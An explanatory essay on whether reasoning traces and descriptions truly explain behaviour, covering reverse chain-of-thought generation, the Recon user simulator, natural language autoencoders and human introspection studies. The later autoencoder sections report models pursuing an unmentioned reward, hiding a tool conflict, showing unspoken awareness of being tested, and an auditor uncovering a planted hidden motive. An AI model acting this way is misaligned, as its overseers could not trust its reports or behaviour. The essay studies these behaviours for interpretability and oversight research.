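### Three measures of dependence on the answer

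Rejection sampling and TRICE are impractical when the known answer is a page of advice, so developers go back to showing the model the answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term *reverse chain-of-thought generation* for writing a reasoning trace from a question and its known answer.

They describe the problem as a mismatch between training and use. The model that writes the traces sees both the question Q and the answer A, so it draws each trace R from P(R | Q, A). The model that learns from these traces must later work from the question alone, under P(R | Q). Their P(R | Q, A) is the distribution of traces a model writes when it sees the answer, which need not match the posterior given by Bayes' rule. To find out how strongly the answer shapes a trace, they defined three measures, given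 here with c, a and r.

*Lexical anchoring* is the share of the answer's distinctive vocabulary that turns up in the trace:

A_lex = Σ idf(w) · min(n_r(w), n_a(w)) / Σ idf(w) · n_a(w)

Both sums run over the content words w that occur in the answer but not in the question. The counts n_r(w) and n_a(w) are the number of times w occurs in the trace and in the answer, and the weight idf(w) is larger for rarer words. The score is 0 if the trace contains none of these words and 1 if it contains each of them at least as often as the answer does.

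*Trajectory anchoring* is the amount by which seeing the answer makes the trace's next token easier to predict:

A_traj = average over t of [H(next token | c, r up to t) − H(next token | c, a, r up to t)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token is certain to come next. Suppose a trace has reached "so the best approach is". Many continuations are possible for a reader who has seen only the question, but fewer for one who has also seen the answer. The formula averages this difference in entropy over the trace, though Peng and colleagues sampled it at five points.

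*Probabilistic anchoring* runs in the other direction and measures how much easier the trace makes it to predict the answer:

A_prob = [ℓ(a | c, r) − ℓ(a | c)] / [−ℓ(a | c)], limited to the range 0 to 1

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, in bits. If the average surprisal is 2 bits per token when the model is given only the question, and 1.5 bits when it is also given the trace, then A_prob is 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. A high score is hard to interpret, because good reasoning should also make its conclusion easier to predict. Zhu and colleagues rate a trace more highly if a model can recover the hidden action from it.

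### Hiding the answer and planning around it

Peng and colleagues took 10,000 questions that people had put to chatbots and obtained polished replies from a large model, Qwen3-Max. A smaller model then wrote traces for these replies under four sets of instructions. Under the neutral prompt, it had to explain the reply. The suppression prompt also included, three times, an instruction not to reveal or hint at the reply in the explanation. A stronger version added a threat of severe punishment "by the Almighty Ruler" for any leak.

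In the fourth method, the model can see the answer throughout. It first writes a *skeleton*, a numbered plan in which each line has a tag, such as "inference" or "evaluation", and describes an operation without its result ("calculate the ratio", not "calculate 0.5"). It then follows the skeleton to write the full trace.

| Instructions | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
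| Suppression | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Stronger suppression | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced word overlap, but trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.7 with the stronger prompt. The skeleton lowered all three scores.

These scores are rescaled so that traces the model wrote from the question alone set the low end and the median of the four methods is 50. The unscaled trajectory scores are 31.5 for the neutral prompt, 34.7 for both suppression prompts, 22.8 for the skeleton and 2.3 for traces written from the question alone. The skeleton clearly improves on the neutral prompt, but its traces still depend on the answer about ten times as much as those written from the question alone.

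Peng and colleagues explain the suppression result with psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory of ironic processes. People who try not to think of a white bear have to keep checking whether they are thinking of one, which keeps the bear in mind. Similarly, a model that must not reveal an answer may have to keep track of it at every token.

The evidence for this is thin. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, the rise was only from 49.6 to 50.8, or to 50.4 with the stronger prompt. Two other suppression variants, reported only in an appendix, scored 30.4 and 29.9 on the unscaled measure, slightly below the neutral prompt. An earlier version of the work reported an ironic increase on a different measure, but Peng and colleagues dropped that measure after a cleaner rerun did not support the increase. They list their theory's predictions about the model's internals, such as more attention to the answer while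 it writes, but leave the tests to future work.

Trajectory anchoring could also rise without any special monitoring, because a text that avoids certain words is easier to predict for a reader who knows which words those are. The safer conclusion is that these prompts did little to make the traces independent of the answer, and that counting shared words would have made the prompts look more effective than they were.

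### What models learn from the traces

The larger question is whether any of this affects a model that trains on the traces. Peng and colleagues generated traces for 100,000 questions and fine-tuned several models on them. They also tested a *distilled* version of the skeleton method, in which a model specially trained to write skeletons and traces produced the training examples. AIME 2025 is a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and Qwen3-8B did much worse on it after training:

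| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 70.0 |
| Neutral traces | 33.3 |
| Suppression traces | 35.0 |
| Stronger suppression | 33.3 |
| Skeleton traces | 40.0 |
| Distilled skeleton traces | 44.2 |

Peng and colleagues call the fall from 70.0 to 33.3 the most striking evidence that answer-visible traces teach harmful habits. But they also attribute it to the training data, which contained little competition-level mathematics, and they do not work out how much of the loss each cause explains. The distilled skeleton recovers 10.9 of the 36.7 lost points, or about 30%, but that version also used a different model to write the traces. The prompted skeleton recovers 6.7 points, or two problems out of 30, but none for the larger Qwen3-32B.

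The rest of the loss could come from the missing mathematics, the dependence on the answer that remains in skeleton traces, or something else about the fine-tuning. Training the same model on forward reasoning for the same questions would have helped separate these possibilities, but the AIME comparison has no such control.

Peng and colleagues compared these methods with forward reasoning on ArenaHard, a test in which an AI judge rates replies to difficult user requests. Using 16,000 training examples, they had a strong model reason from the question three times and keep the attempt it judged best. Training on these attempts gave a score of 46.7, against 45.2 for single attempts. Neutral answer-visible traces gave 44.0, so having a polished answer to work back from helped less than letting the model reason forwards. Skeleton traces gave 48.2 and the distilled version 55.1. With a different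 model as teacher and judge, the prompted skeleton's lead over best-of-three shrank to 0.4 points (39.6 against 39.2). The methods also differ in more than the direction of reasoning, since the reverse methods start from polished replies that the forward method lacks.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the missing control in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B write two sets of reasoning traces for the same 935 maths problems. For one set, the model was given only the problem. For the other, it was also given the answer and told to write reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only traces with correct answers, then trained a separate copy of the model on each set in the same way.

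On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on answer-blind traces scored 95.1, close to the original model's 95.2, while the copy trained on answer-visible traces scored 78.9. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the two copies scored 71.7 and 44.4, respectively. A shortage of mathematics cannot explain this gap, because both training sets consisted entirely of mathematics. Trace length cannot explain it either, because when Lee and colleagues cut the answer-blind traces to match the shorter answer-visible ones, the trained model still scored 95.0 on MATH-500.

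Most of the harm came from the instruction to argue towards a given conclusion, and seeing the answer did little by itself. When Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible but told the model to derive it before stating it, the MATH-500 score rose from 78.9 to 90.7. Two more neutral instructions brought it to 93.7 and 94.3.

This agrees with the theory. The answer-blind set also depends on the answer, but only through the filter that discarded failed traces, which is rejection sampling. This filtering did no harm because the traces came from the process the model would have to use later.

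The bad habits show up when the trained models work on new problems without seeing the answer. The copy trained on traces written with the answer in view stated its eventual answer within the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, against 36.5% for the other copy. It also failed to produce any answer within the token limit on 7.4% of problems, against 0.4%. Lee and colleagues suggest that because it was trained on short traces that involved no searching, it hadn't learned how to finish a search.

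They found no penalty on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, whereas Peng and colleagues' Qwen3-8B lost 8.6 points on a multiple-choice science test after training on neutral traces. The set-ups differ too much for a firm conclusion, but this is another reason to suspect that visible answers were not the only cause of Peng and colleagues' losses.

Traces written from a solution may do harm because they leave out doubt. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". A model used 182.5 of them per response when working unaided and 8.8 with a full worked solution in view. Training the model on 800 correct guided responses cut its AIME 2025 score from 37.9 to 12.7, while training on 800 unaided responses brought it to 40.0. The guided responses were also about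 a sixth as long, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of doubt from that of length. When Kim and colleagues showed the model only the final write-up of the solution, without the exploratory thinking behind it, it still used 159.8 of these words per response. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that seeing the answer is not enough to cause most of the harm.

Training on reasoning written with the answer in view may also increase a model's expressed doubt instead of removing it. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), the trained model corrected itself more often than its teacher, apparently because it had learned from traces that mentioned the true diagnosis to argue with a "ground truth" it was no longer given. After the researchers filtered out such traces, self-corrections fell from 0.83 to 0.15 per response.

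### Good training text and true explanations

These experiments show that a visible answer can measurably affect a trace and that models can learn worse habits from such traces. They do not show that a trace with low anchoring describes how anyone reached the answer, because all three of Peng and colleagues' measures compare the trace only with the question and the answer.

We know roughly how the replies in their experiment were produced. Qwen3-Max wrote several drafts of each reply, scored them, merged the best parts into new drafts and repeated the cycle. A different model then wrote a trace in which someone plans, recalls facts, draws inferences and checks them. The skeleton makes such a trace more useful for training, but no one reached the reply by reasoning that way, and the trace does not mention the drafts.

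A true explanation can also be heavily anchored to the answer. "I like orange juice" repeats words from the order it explains, but it may still be the customer's reason. When a model works backwards from a hinted answer, as in the trigonometry problem, a faithful account of its reasoning would have to state the answer in the first line.

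## Testing whether an explanation can reproduce the action

If "I like orange juice" is a good explanation of a café order, someone who reads it and knows the menu should be able to guess the order. Researchers can measure this with a *reconstruction test*, in which they hide the action, have a model predict it from the context and the explanation, and compare the prediction with what the person did. The test requires only a record of the situation and the action, so researchers can use it even when nobody can question the person.

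### How Recon chooses among explanations

Zhu and colleagues built Recon around this test. They wanted better *user simulators*, language models that predict what a particular person will say next. Their simulator receives the current conversation, along with eight similar conversations from the person's past and the replies the person gave. Each past example also includes a reasoning trace, in the hope that the simulator will pick up how the person thinks as well as how they talk. Nobody recorded what these people were thinking, so a language model has to write the traces. Recon then selects among them:

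1. A model reads a past conversation and the person's real reply, then writes four candidate traces. Its instructions ask for an inner monologue that leads to the reply without quoting it or alluding to it.
2. For each trace, a model reads the conversation and the trace, but not the reply, and writes the reply it expects.
3. A judge, also a language model, compares the four predicted replies with the real one and scores each for style, intent and values.
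4. The researchers keep the trace whose predicted reply scored highest.

All four candidates are rationalizations, because the model that wrote them had seen the reply.

The data cover eight people in four settings: US Supreme Court Justices Antonin Scalia and William Brennan in oral arguments, Tony Blair and David Cameron at Prime Minister's Questions, the podcast hosts Lex Fridman and Tim Ferriss, and two Reddit users who comment on strangers' personal disputes. The data include about 4,000 past replies from each person for the simulator to draw on and about 500 for testing. Brennan's turns average 16 words, and one Reddit user's average 204.

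### Small gains in predicting the next reply

Zhu and colleagues compared Recon with ordinary rationalization, which uses one trace per example and no selection. Both versions of the simulator saw the same new conversation and past examples, and only the traces differed. A judge decided which predicted reply was closer to the real one. The win rates leave out ties, so 50% means no difference.

| Traces | Judge | Wins over ordinary rationalization |
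|---|---|---|
| Recon, with Qwen3-8B | The model that selected the traces | 54.7% |
| Recon, with GPT-5-mini | The same model | 53.5% |
| Recon, with Qwen3-8B | An independent model | 52.1% |
| Recon, with GPT-5-mini | Two people | 60.7% |
| Reasoning trained only to yield the right reply | The model that selected Recon's traces | 38.4% |

Recon seems to help only a little. The first two figures probably overstate its benefit, because the same model chose the traces and judged the results. Under the independent judge, the figure for Qwen3-8B fell to 52.1%, with a confidence interval of 50.4% to 53.9%, and only the Supreme Court data showed a clear gain. The human raters were more favourable, but they saw only 100 pairs of replies, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten points, and they agreed on only 68% of the pairs.

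The help appears to depend on having traces about the right person. On the Supreme Court data, Recon won 61.3% of comparisons against ordinary rationalizations, but only 49.0% when the past examples and their traces came from a different person. The traces therefore contain something specific to the individual, although this could be a habit of cross-examining lawyers rather than a way of thinking. Recon won 62.7% of comparisons against a simulator with no traces at all. This is only slightly higher than its rate against ordinary rationalizations, which is weak evidence that those rationalizations added little.

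The 38.4% in the last row is the most surprising result. Zhu and colleagues trained a model to write reasoning and then a reply from the context alone, and rewarded it only for how closely the reply matched the real one. They then used its reasoning as traces. The simulator did worse with this context-elicited reasoning than with ordinary rationalizations. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning which helps one model reach the right reply need not be interpretable or useful to another. The trained model also wrote each trace without seeing the real reply, so the trace could lead to a different reply from the one that followed it in the example, and this mismatch may have contributed to the result.

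Recon rests on the assumption that traces closer to a person's real reasoning lead to better predictions. Zhu and colleagues could not check this on people, so they replaced the podcast hosts with GPT-5-mini and recorded the reasoning it wrote before its replies. Qwen3-8B then predicted GPT-5-mini's replies to new conversations, using examples that contained either the recorded reasoning or Qwen3-8B's own rationalizations. Predictions made with the recorded reasoning won 56.4% of 307 judgments.

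This supports the assumption, provided that GPT-5-mini's written reasoning was close to what produced its replies. But it shows that true traces tend to be useful, and Recon depends on the converse, that useful traces tend to be true. Zhu and colleagues say the check does not establish that their method recovers a person's real reasoning.

### What the score leaves out

Recon's score is a rough estimate of the likelihood in Bayes' rule, p(a | c, r). It ignores the prior, p(r | c).

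Suppose that 1% of the café's customers come in because a doctor has told them to drink orange juice every day, and that 95% of these customers order it. The rates for the other reasons stay the same, and their priors fall slightly so that all the priors still add up to 100%.

| Reason | Prior | Chance of ordering juice | Probability after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst | 0.594 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
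| Liking juice | 0.198 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Wanting vitamins | 0.198 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Doctor's orders | 0.010 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

An observer who always picks whichever reason best reproduces the action will choose the doctor's orders every time, although they account for only 3% of juice orders. That observer will never choose thirst, the true reason for about one juice order in five. An action can be fairly unlikely even given its true reason, so an explanation isn't shown to be false just because it reproduces the action poorly.

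The prior still has some indirect influence on Recon. The model that writes the candidates will tend to write reasons that are natural in the context, and Recon chooses from only four. To turn such candidates into a fair sample from the posterior, one would have to weight each of them by

p(r | c) · p(a | c, r) / q(r | c, a)

where q is the probability that the writer produces the trace r after seeing the action. The division corrects for reasons that the writer offers too often. Recon uses only the likelihood, and it takes the best candidate instead of sampling.

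The likelihood is highest of all for a trace that contains the action. "I have decided to order orange juice" allows a perfect reconstruction and explains nothing. Recon's instructions therefore forbid the writer to mention the reply. Zhu and colleagues also tried training a writer with the reconstruction score as its reward, and there they added a penalty:

reward = average score for style, intent and values − 2 × (1 if the trace repeats the reply, otherwise 0)

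The average score is at most 1, so a trace that copies the reply can get at most −1, which is worse than the worst original trace. The only test of this version was on the prime ministers. It won 70.0% of comparisons when a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote the traces, but only 50.0% with Qwen3-8B.

The penalty covers close paraphrases as well as exact copies, but a trace can reveal an action without repeating it. For example, "I want something cold, orange and freshly squeezed" reveals the choice of orange juice without using the word "juice". Under the writing instructions, each trace is even supposed to arrive at what to say, why and how, so a trace that is mostly an outline of the reply would satisfy them.

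*OmniSimulator* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), another user simulator, predicts what people do on a short-video platform. For yes-or-no actions, it hides the outcome from the model that writes the traces, because showing it would encourage rationalization, and keeps only traces that reach the right answer. If several do, it chooses the one to which that model assigns the highest average probability per token. For these actions, that probability serves as a rough version of the prior that Recon leaves out.

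Chen and colleagues could not do this for every kind of action. They give the writer an approximate range when the action is a number, and the exact words when it is something the user said. Their filter also discards any case where no trace reaches the right answer, and most of these are difficult yes-or-no decisions. The training examples therefore underrepresent the behaviour that the writer found hardest to predict, and a person's reasons may be least obvious in those cases.

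In *PsyMemBehav*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) simulate social-media users. The writer of each reasoning trace sees the real action throughout, and a judge keeps the traces that are consistent with the user's profile, past behaviour and current thread. The paper treats these traces "not as ground-truth cognition" but as structured training material, and does not claim to recover a unique process behind the behaviour. The larger simulator still ranked first on 11 of 12 measures of individual behaviour, in a comparison that included GPT-5.4. Developers who only want good predictions can reasonably accept such traces, since a simulator can learn from reasoning that no user actually did.

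### A disagreement about recoverable answers

Zhu and colleagues select traces from which a model can recover the action. Peng and colleagues measure nearly the same thing, which they call probabilistic anchoring, but they treat a high value as a symptom of rationalization, so their method tries to avoid traces that Zhu and colleagues would keep.

Peng and colleagues object only to a disproportionately high score, which suggests that the trace contains the answer in disguised form. To calibrate their measures, they constructed such a trace by taking reasoning that a model had written without seeing the answer, then adding neutral padding and an unordered list of terms from the answer. The list made the answer easier to recover but did not improve the reasoning.

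A low score can also be misleading, because a trace may be vague or off topic. Peng and colleagues checked whether their skeleton traces still matched the real reply in request, position and type of answer. The traces scored 0.989 on this check, against 0.994 to 0.996 for the other methods, so being off topic did not explain their lower recoverability.

Part of the disagreement is about what the traces are for. Peng and colleagues want to train a model that will have only the question, while Zhu and colleagues want to learn about a particular person. A menu does not show whether a customer likes orange juice. That information has to come from what the customer did, so a trace that any stranger could have written from the menu will not help predict the customer's next order.

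But Recon's score does not distinguish information about the person from information about the single action. "I like orange juice" helps to predict both today's order and tomorrow's, while "I want something cold, orange and freshly squeezed" may predict today's better and tomorrow's worse. Zhu and colleagues' main comparison is a harder test than the selection step, because traces from old conversations have to improve predictions in new ones. The modest win rates in that comparison are better evidence for Recon than a high reconstruction score would be.

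Traces that GPT-5-mini wrote and selected also helped Qwen3-8B, with a win rate of 52.4%, which is some evidence that the traces are not a code only the model that wrote them can use. Traces from Qwen3-8B did not significantly help GPT-5-mini.

### Reconstructing a model's internal state

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, apply the reconstruction test to activations instead of actions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with a *target* model and take one of its activations, h, from a layer in the middle or later part of the network. A second model, the *verbalizer*, receives h in the place where it would normally receive a token, and writes a description z. A third model, the *reconstructor*, reads only z and produces an estimate of h. Both helpers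 are modified copies of the target. Training makes this error as small as possible:

L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The double bars stand for distance, so L is the average squared distance between the real activation and the estimate. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the estimate is closer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*:

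FVE = 1 − L / (error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models, leaving 20% to 40% of the error that guessing the average would produce.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public announcement of the method, explains that researchers can't check a description of an activation directly because nobody knows what the activation encodes. They instead count a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation.

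Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective does not require the description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. They now start by training both helpers on passages summarized by Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. A further penalty keeps the verbalizer close to this style. The readable English therefore comes from Claude's guesses about the target, and the reconstruction reward then adjusts the content.

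They also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that even a perfect score would not show that a description is true. The reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation, not a correct account of what the activation does.

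A description might say that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough for the reconstructor to find the activation, deleting the claim about bad news would not change the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might not change the score either, even though at least one of the two claims may be false.

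Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the claim about purpose could also affect the reconstruction. It would then be credited for moving the estimate closer to the real activation, which a false claim can do if it uses the right sort of words. They compare the description to a witness's account of a suspect's appearance, which can be good enough for a police lineup without establishing what the suspect did.

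The reconstruction test therefore tests *sufficiency*, meaning whether a text contains enough information for a given reader to recover the hidden action or activation. It doesn't establish whether the text is true, because it never compares the text with what produced the action or with what the activation does in the model. The same applies to Recon, where a trace can identify a prime minister's reply by outlining it and still give the wrong reason for it.

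Interventions can supply the missing comparison. Šekrst and Geld give the example of asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they suppressed it and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, the swap should not have had this effect.

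### High scores with false descriptions

The argument so far shows that a false description could score well. Several experiments have since found that this happens often.

The engineer Slava Chalnev developed a similar method independently of the Anthropic team. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. Yet simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. Chalnev took the 95.7% mostly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, rather than as evidence that the descriptions were good.

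Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured usefulness and accuracy separately in four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge that read only the description picked the text's real continuation from ten options 96.6% to 99.0% of the time. A judge that also read the source text found that it contradicted or did not support 76.3% to 92.6% of the claims in the descriptions. In one source text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text gave someone's real name, but it included several invented names, such as Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

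Some claims counted in these error rates may be true of the model even though the source text doesn't support them. If a model is planning to end a line with "rabbit", a correct description might mention a rabbit before the word appears in the text. But invented names that contradict the source are still errors.

Lek and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on three open models and found that the descriptions became less reliable as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. However, their index of unreliability also includes writing defects, and two things that both increase during training will be correlated even if neither causes the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, so neither study found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more accurate.

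The squared-error objective has a blind spot that may contribute to this. Activations and estimates both have length 1, so the smallest possible expected error for a description z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations compatible with z. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but east and west average to zero, as all four directions do. The smallest possible error is 2 with or without the description, so the verbalizer gets no credit for it. Lek and colleagues gave the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewarded descriptions that helped to remove the noise, which gives credit for ruling out north and south. On the model Gemma-3-12B, this reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 77.8% to 60.8%, with almost no loss of usefulness.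 Most claims still failed the check.

An experiment from mid-2026 tested how much the starting descriptions matter. The researchers trained two autoencoders on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, one in the normal way and one starting from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. Their final reconstruction scores were nearly the same, at 0.70 and 0.68. A judge found 7.6% of the normal version's claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the other's. The normal version had started at 21%, so training it to reconstruct had made its descriptions less plausible.

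The same researchers added an irrelevant sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting description. Training removed it completely within about an eighth of the run. The reward therefore eliminates text that does not help with reconstruction but leaves false text that does. The deliberately false descriptions may have helped partly because they usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder whose starting descriptions covered only the end of the passage reached 0.67.

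The verbalizer and reconstructor also train together, so the reconstructor can learn to use the verbalizer's errors. If the verbalizer regularly names the wrong king when a passage concerns a certain dynasty, the reconstructor can still infer the dynasty from the name. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the jointly trained reconstructor's score with that of an independent one. An independent reconstructor is a sensible safeguard against a private code between the two models, but it too can identify the right activation from a false statement that is close to the truth.

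Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims about the source text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and that deleting false claims related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. They consider the effect too noisy to verify individual claims. Šekrst and Geld think one would expect this ordering if the score rewarded closeness to the right subject, since true claims are usually the closest. The experiment tested only claims about the source text, so it provides no evidence about claims concerning the model's reasons.

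### Changing the description and then the model

The developers do not treat a good reconstruction as proof. They advise reading descriptions for recurring themes, giving more weight to claims that appear at several neighbouring tokens, and checking any important conclusion with another method. They did this themselves in their main case studies.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the descriptions suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse and used the reconstructor to turn the old and new versions into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's activation at the line break. When this change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.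 The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the intervention might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem: the researchers asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and applied the difference to the model, it gave odd numbers more often. This is better evidence that the activation affected the choice, although the behaviour was fragile and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

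Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal connection, but question whether the state is a belief about rewards. It could also be a representation of the instructions or a tendency to produce a certain output, and either might respond to the intervention in the same way.

The developers had more direct support for a description of how the model handled a rigged calculator. The correct answer was 491, the tool returned 492, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and was relying on it. The researchers then traced which internal features contributed to the reply and found that the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's result. This independent method supported a claim about what the model's internal state did, as well as what it was about.

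Such support is harder to find for the claim that a model believes it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs of this belief 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The signs became less common, or at least no more common, when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. They also increased or decreased as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness of testing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the method can detect unspoken awareness. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way, so the experiments support the existence of some relevant state but don't confirm that it is a belief about being tested.

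One proposal is to report the part of a description that identifies a state separately from the part about what the state does. Researchers could then edit a claim about what the state does and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it does, they can apply the difference between the two reconstructions to the model and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

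Even unverified descriptions can be useful leads. Anthropic gave an AI auditor a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. With the descriptions, but without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other tools. The researchers could check the auditor's answers because they had planted the motive, but nobody knows the correct answer when an ordinary model is suspected of hiding a goal.

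## Experiments on people whose choices were secretly influenced

Psychologists can check people's explanations of their own behaviour much as Anthropic checked its auditor's answers, by planting something only they know about. They secretly influence a choice, or swap its result for another, and then ask the person for a reason. If the person leaves out a cause the experimenter controlled, or cites something that made no difference, the explanation is at least partly wrong, even if it sounds sensible.

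*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an early experiment of this kind, which the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and set it swinging, but most people did not think of it. After several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords in motion. People then typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even under persistent questioning.

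Maier first showed some people a hint he knew was useless, twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the twirling had helped and the swinging had not. Nisbett and Wilson therefore doubted that even the people who correctly credited the swinging cord had noticed its effect, since they may have guessed correctly.

### Identical stockings and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In their best-known study, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair nearly four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

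Nisbett and Wilson made this finding by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people with the smell of the garments. They guessed that people had kept their shopping habit of looking at everything before deciding, which would favour whatever they saw last.

In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". On average, learning the relevant pair raised the share who gave the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when asked to explain their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

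People also credited causes that had no detectable effect. In one experiment, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

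To find out where such explanations come from, Nisbett and a colleague had participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five facts about her, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants judged her in four respects and said how much each fact had influenced each judgment. For comparison, observers who had not seen the file predicted how such facts would influence someone. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

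| Judgment of the applicant | Participants' reports and observers' predictions | Participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathetic | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants knew what had influenced their judgment of her intelligence, but the observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three judgments, participants were no more accurate than the observers and made similar mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying shared theories about what usually influences people. Someone who explains a choice this way is like the health columnist at the café, whose explanation reflects general beliefs about customers. Such an explanation will be right when the real cause is obvious.

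They proposed that a correct report should count as evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's. This standard is sensible, but the agreement between participants and observers is not conclusive. Two accurate reports will agree however each person arrived at them, so the figures for intelligence do not show that participants were guessing. The shared mistakes are better evidence, but each correlation compares averages for only five facts, so the low correlations are very uncertain.

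Davidson thought that people are rarely wrong about their own reasons. These studies do not show how rare such errors are, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They admitted this, and added that their own predictions about what would influence people had been no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### What a group result shows about one person

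The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that an effect on a group does not reveal what any individual in it had access to. In the detergent study, about 20 of every 100 students who had learned the relevant word pair answered "Tide", and about 10 would have done so without learning it. If the pair discouraged nobody from saying "Tide", then about half of those who said it were not influenced by the pair. For them, "my mother uses Tide" may have been the true explanation, but the experiment cannot identify which students they were.

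An individual student also could not observe the effect, because it was a difference between people who had learned the pair and people who had not. Nisbett and Wilson partly conceded the point, acknowledging that their planted causes may have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, so people could have been right that something else mattered more. They also acknowledged that some people, to avoid looking foolish, may have denied that the position of the stockings influenced them.

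K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who defended the use of verbal reports in psychology, distinguished between asking people what they were attending to and asking them why they did something. People can report what they were attending to, especially if they think aloud while working on a problem. To say why they did something, they have to infer a cause, which they may never have attended to. A shopper might accurately report "I looked at the last pair and it seemed finer", then wrongly infer that they chose it for its knit.

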